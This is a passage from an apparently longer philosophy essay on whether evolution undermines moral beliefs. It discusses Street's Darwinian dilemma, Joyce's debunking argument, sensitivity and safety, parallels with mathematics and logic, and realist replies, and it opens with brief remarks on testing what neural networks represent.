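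Researchers could tell Liu and colleagues' two kinds of network apart by giving a simulated planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to all 100 past positions should then predict the wrong positions, because the positions from before the push belong to a different orbit. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should recover after one step.

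Passing this test would not show that networks generally converge on the world's structure. To test that, researchers could simulate a world and train some networks on pictures of it and others on written descriptions. They would vary the number and variety of tasks, then compare the finest distinctions each network makes with the true states of the simulation and with the distinctions other networks make. They would also alter the internal activity that seems to represent, for example, a planet's position, and check whether the network's predictions change as if the planet had moved. If more varied tasks brought the networks closer to one another but not to the simulated world, they would be converging on a shared interface.

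## Whether evolution undermines moral beliefs but not perceptual ones

Researchers can check a network's representations against the simulation that produced its data, but nobody has a record of the moral facts, if there are any, to check moral beliefs against. Some philosophers have therefore looked at where moral beliefs come from, and argue that natural selection would have produced them whether or not they were true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it treats a belief's origin as a reason to stop trusting it. Plantinga's argument against naturalism covers all our beliefs, but moral debunkers usually want their argument to leave perceptual beliefs intact.

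We have to mention lions to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a lion was coming, since lions ate people who didn't notice them. But we can explain why it helped them to believe that parents must care for their children even if parents have no such duty, since people who believed this cared for their children, more of whom survived. Sinclair draws the same contrast in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. The capacity to form beliefs about boulders plausibly spread partly because it responds to where boulders are, whereas on the debunkers' account, the capacity for moral judgment spread only because of the behavior it causes.

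### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value. Realists hold that some things are good, or some acts right, independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
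2. Realists must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the independent truths about value or that it has led us toward them.
3. If it has nothing to do with them, most of our evaluative judgments are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it has led us toward them, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they grasped these truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
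5. Realism therefore can't account for the influence of selection, and we should reject it.

In support of the influence of selection, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that one good turn deserves another. Biologists can explain such patterns. By Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping a relative if

rB > C,

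where B is the relative's gain in offspring, C is the helper's loss, and r is how closely they are related. For full sisters r is 1/2, so selection favors a woman's giving up one child if this lets her sister raise three more, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

Street thinks people inherit tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than judgments themselves. A chimpanzee, for example, seems to feel that helping is called for when another chimpanzee that has helped it needs help. Culture and reflection then shape people's feelings into judgments. Street thinks that if we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs they didn't father, our considered judgments would have been different too.

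Street compares selection that has nothing to do with truth to wind and tides acting on a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by chance. A realist could answer that rational reflection lets us steer. She replies that we can test an evaluative judgment only against other evaluative judgments, so if most of them were wrong to begin with, reflection would not correct them.

She offers a simpler explanation than the idea that selection led us toward the truth. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children did better because the judgment made them care for their children, whether or not it was true. This also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as favoring one's own group over outsiders. A realist who says that selection favored true judgments cannot explain these tendencies. But in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues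 that the three main objections to this realist explanation are flawed.

### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce reached a different conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He asks us to imagine someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and then discovers that a pill gave him this belief. The discovery doesn't show that Napoleon won, but the man should stop trusting the belief until he finds other evidence. Joyce thinks that learning how morality evolved puts us in the same position. Sinclair's reconstruction of the argument, slightly simplified, is:

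1. We can explain all human moral judgments by evolution, together with other causes that are equally unrelated to moral truth.
2. These explanations don't assume that any of the judgments are true.
3. If we can explain a judgment without assuming that it is true, the judgment is not justified.
4. Therefore no human moral judgment is justified.

According to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on Joyce's earlier work, he thinks selection gave people a disposition to believe in obligations, not just a desire to help, because desires are unreliable. A stronger desire can override the desire to help, and tired or distracted people may neglect it.

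Street keeps our moral beliefs and gives up realism, while Joyce concludes that the beliefs are unjustified. In *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane objects to Street's choice. If a man tells us about a new species of bird and we learn that he is a pathological liar, we should doubt what he said, not that facts about birds are independent of us. Street can reply that we have no other reason to believe the liar, whereas she finds it far-fetched that most of our evaluative judgments are false. Her argument will therefore persuade only people who are more confident in their evaluative judgments than in realism.

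### What a belief needs

Joyce's argument depends on a principle about when a belief is justified. Philosophers have discussed three that might serve:

- **Explanatory connection:** the truth of the belief is part of the best explanation of why we hold it.
- **Sensitivity:** if the belief were false, we would not hold it.
- **Safety:** we could not easily have had a false belief about the matter.

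The belief that there is a lion ahead usually satisfies all three conditions. But suppose the lion is standing at dusk among bushes that look like lions. If the lion had been elsewhere, the observer would have mistaken a bush for a lion. The lion still explains her belief, but the belief is neither sensitive nor safe.

If selection favored the belief that causing needless agony is wrong because it promoted cooperation, the belief's truth plays no part in explaining why we hold it. The belief can still be both sensitive and safe. Many philosophers think that such a basic moral principle, if true at all, is true in every possible situation, so there is no possible situation in which it is false and we still believe it. Under the usual rules for conditionals, it is then true that we would not believe the principle if it were false, which makes the belief sensitive. If selection was also bound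 to give us the belief, we could not easily have had a different one, so the belief is also safe.

Clarke-Doane points out that debunkers who portray our moral beliefs as inevitable ironically make them safer. Street's comparison with lions suggests instead that we might have had other moral beliefs. Mogensen (2014) concludes in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* that debunking arguments fail if they rest on the lack of selection for moral truth, but that one based on the arbitrariness of our evolutionary history can succeed. Such an argument needs evidence about which other moralities our ancestors could easily have evolved. Like male lions, male gorillas and langurs sometimes kill infants they didn't father, so Street's example may be less remote for a primate than it sounds.

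Requiring an explanatory connection also has odd results. Sinclair notes that we are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in causing the belief. He adds that a particular moral judgment can respond to what makes it true even if moral truth plays no part in explaining it. For example, the agony that torture causes may lead someone to judge that Jones acts wrongly in torturing a man. If the agony is also what makes the act wrong, she would not have made the judgment about a harmless act.

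Clarke-Doane proposes that information can undermine all our beliefs of a kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. To test this, we can change Joyce's pill so that everyone unavoidably receives one that makes them believe a certain 40-digit number is prime. If the number is prime, it could not have been otherwise, and nobody could easily have believed anything else, so the belief is sensitive and safe. Yet anyone who learned about the pill should surely check the number before trusting the belief. A defender could reply that the relevant method is believing whatever a pill makes one believe, which could easily have led to an error about some other number. Whether the belief counts as safe then depends on how broadly we describe the method. Clarke-Doane and Dan Baras defended the proposal against objections in 2021.

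### Counting lions

Joyce accepts that his argument would be absurd if it also undermined the belief that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks it doesn't, because we can't explain how that belief helped our ancestors without assuming that it is true. For example, someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 0, and sees one lion to the left and another to the right, may walk out of hiding and die.

Clarke-Doane answers that the explanation needs only the fact that if there is exactly one lion on the left, exactly one on the right, and none in both places, then there are exactly two. Logicians can state this fact without referring to numbers, using only expressions such as "there is", "not" and "is the same as". The sentence "1 + 1 = 2", taken literally, is about numbers. The evolutionary explanation may therefore leave out facts about numbers just as it leaves out facts about duties. *Morality and Mathematics* (2012)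 concludes that evolution challenges realism about mathematics as much as it challenges realism about morality.

Gilbert Harman noted in 1977 that scientists use mathematics to explain observations but never seem to use moral principles this way. Their use of mathematics might justify our mathematical beliefs. But Clarke-Doane's *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* distinguishes justifying beliefs from explaining why they are reliable, and physicists' use of mathematics doesn't explain how our beliefs came to match the facts about numbers.

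Logic raises a similar question about whether evolution can explain why our beliefs are reliable. Every logical truth follows from every explanation, so the truth of our logical beliefs follows trivially from any account of their origin, but this doesn't show why we are reliable. In papers published in 2010 and 2013, Joshua Schechter argued that there is no general reason to think evolution couldn't explain this reliability. We only have to imagine animals that reason differently, not a world with different logical truths. If two lions enter a thicket and one leaves, an animal that concludes that one is still inside will do better than one that concludes that the thicket is empty.

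Such cases leave some questions of logic open. Intuitionists, for example, reject the general rule that either a statement or its negation must be true. They agree with other logicians about lions in a thicket and disagree mainly about infinite collections, so selection for reasoning about lions would favor neither side.

### Linking truth to success

In the thicket example, the conclusion that a lion was inside helped the animal because it was true. The moral case seems to lack this link between truth and benefit. In 2013, Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins turned this idea into a general test, on which evolution supports a kind of belief if the truth of those beliefs is linked to the success that led selection to favor them. They call the link a Milvian bridge, after the site near Rome of Constantine's victory in 312, which Christians attributed to their God.

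Evolution does not undermine everyday perceptual beliefs, because believing that there was a lion ahead generally helped our ancestors when there was one. Griffiths and Wilkins deny that truth and fitness are alternatives, since an animal often promotes its fitness by tracking relevant truths as well as its resources allow. They extend this defense to science, arguing that people can use everyday beliefs to judge whether scientific methods work.

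The evolutionary success of religious beliefs isn't evidence that they are true. If belief in a punishing god spread because believers cheated less, for example, it would have spread even if there were no such god. The belief may still be true, and a believer may have other evidence for it.

Whether evolution undermines moral beliefs depends on what moral facts are. If they are independent of human attitudes and interests, nobody has shown how knowing them helped our ancestors. Some naturalists instead identify moral facts with facts about which practices sustain cooperation. Knowing that unpunished cheating destroys trust would have helped our ancestors, so selection could have favored true moral beliefs of this kind. Street asks how we could know that moral facts are facts about cooperation. We would have to rely on our moral judgments, which selection has shaped, so she thinks the dilemma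 returns. Another response, close to Street's own view, is that moral truth doesn't consist in matching anything outside us.

### Realist replies

David Enoch proposed in 2010 that moral beliefs could match independent truths even if no one benefited from their being true. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favors beliefs that lead people to survive, such as the belief that one's life is worth preserving, and on his assumption many of these beliefs are true. The value of survival is a third factor that connects selection with moral truth. If his argument works, realists can accept this connection without saying that selection favored the ability to grasp moral truths, contrary to Street's claim.

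An obvious objection to Enoch is that he assumes a truth about value. Creatures that had evolved to live like lions could assume that killing other males' young is good, and conclude by the same reasoning that selection had led them to the truth. But biologists make the same kind of assumption about perception, since they assume that there are lions when they explain why we see them.

Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that debunkers face a dilemma. If they say that we can't rely on moral beliefs without independent evidence that they are reliable, their argument also undermines perception, because we can't check all our senses without using our senses. If they say instead that we have good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, they have to know something about what is right to show that selection led us away from it.

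A debunker can answer that one perception sometimes counts against another. Someone who thinks she sees a lion may find no tracks, whereas the reasoning about survival would have reassured people whatever values they started with. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, concludes that the debunking arguments are fairly secure if we accept calibrationism, roughly the view that we should be only as confident as our evidence about our own reliability warrants. On this view, the debunker can ask for independent evidence about a faculty we have particular reason to doubt without asking for it about every faculty.

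Other realists think that moral reasoning is no longer limited by its evolutionary origins. William FitzPatrick argues that people use their evolved intelligence for purposes that selection never favored, such as astrophysics, and that trained moral reflection could discover truths in the same way. Street had already replied to a similar suggestion. She argued that an ability to grasp independent truths about value would have to be highly specialized, so it could not have arisen by accident, any more than the human eye could. Her reply is weaker if moral reflection is just general reasoning applied to another subject. But astrophysicists can test their conclusions by observation, and realists have not described an equally independent test for moral conclusions.

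Over the last few centuries many societies have moved toward liberal values, for example by abolishing slavery. Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people came to recognize moral truths. The change was too fast to be mainly genetic, so natural selection alone can't explain it. Critics answer that people may have adopted liberal values out of self-interest, which would explain the change without moral truth.

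Recent work also disputes the evolutionary premises. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises doubts about the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) argues that Joyce's reasons for distrusting moral intuitions don't hold up.

### If perception fell too

Street exempts beliefs about predators because the best explanation of why they helped our ancestors refers to predators. If interface theory is right, that explanation describes only icons. The correct one would refer to payoffs and some unknown state of the world that need not resemble a lion. If justified beliefs require an explanatory connection to the facts, the belief that there is a lion ahead would be no better justified than the belief that parents must care for their children. Beliefs about fossils, chimpanzees and family trees would also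 lose their justification, and they are the evidence that selection shaped our moral judgments. Moral debunkers therefore can't accept the strong form of interface theory without undermining their own premise, which is the same difficulty that critics raise for Hoffman.

Tests of sensitivity and safety would undermine fewer perceptual beliefs. Even if the lions we perceive are icons, the lion icon may appear only when something dangerous is present. The belief that there is something ahead to avoid could then be sensitive and safe, although the belief that it is a large animal would be false.

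Street's account of morality also requires us to get some facts right. As she points out, a tendency to help those who have helped us is useful only if we can tell who they are. For this, perception must preserve the distinction between helpers and cheats, but it need not copy the world. If perception is accurate in the sense that it preserves the distinctions a task requires, and biologists can build on it with instruments and records, they have the distinctions they need to study descent and reproduction. The evolutionary premise can then survive even if perception is inaccurate in other ways.

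Judgments about reasons for belief are harder to defend against evolutionary arguments. Street thinks her dilemma extends to them, so it would cover the judgment that fossils are good evidence for evolution. She can accept this because she thinks truths about reasons depend on our attitudes. But if Joyce's conclusion applied to all judgments about reasons, we wouldn't be justified in thinking we have reason to accept his argument.

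Someone who argues that evolution undermines only moral beliefs can accept that moral judgments respond to real differences, such as the difference between sharing food and stealing it. The disputed belief is that we ought to repay people who share and punish people who steal, and it would have affected our ancestors' behavior in the same way whether or not it was true.
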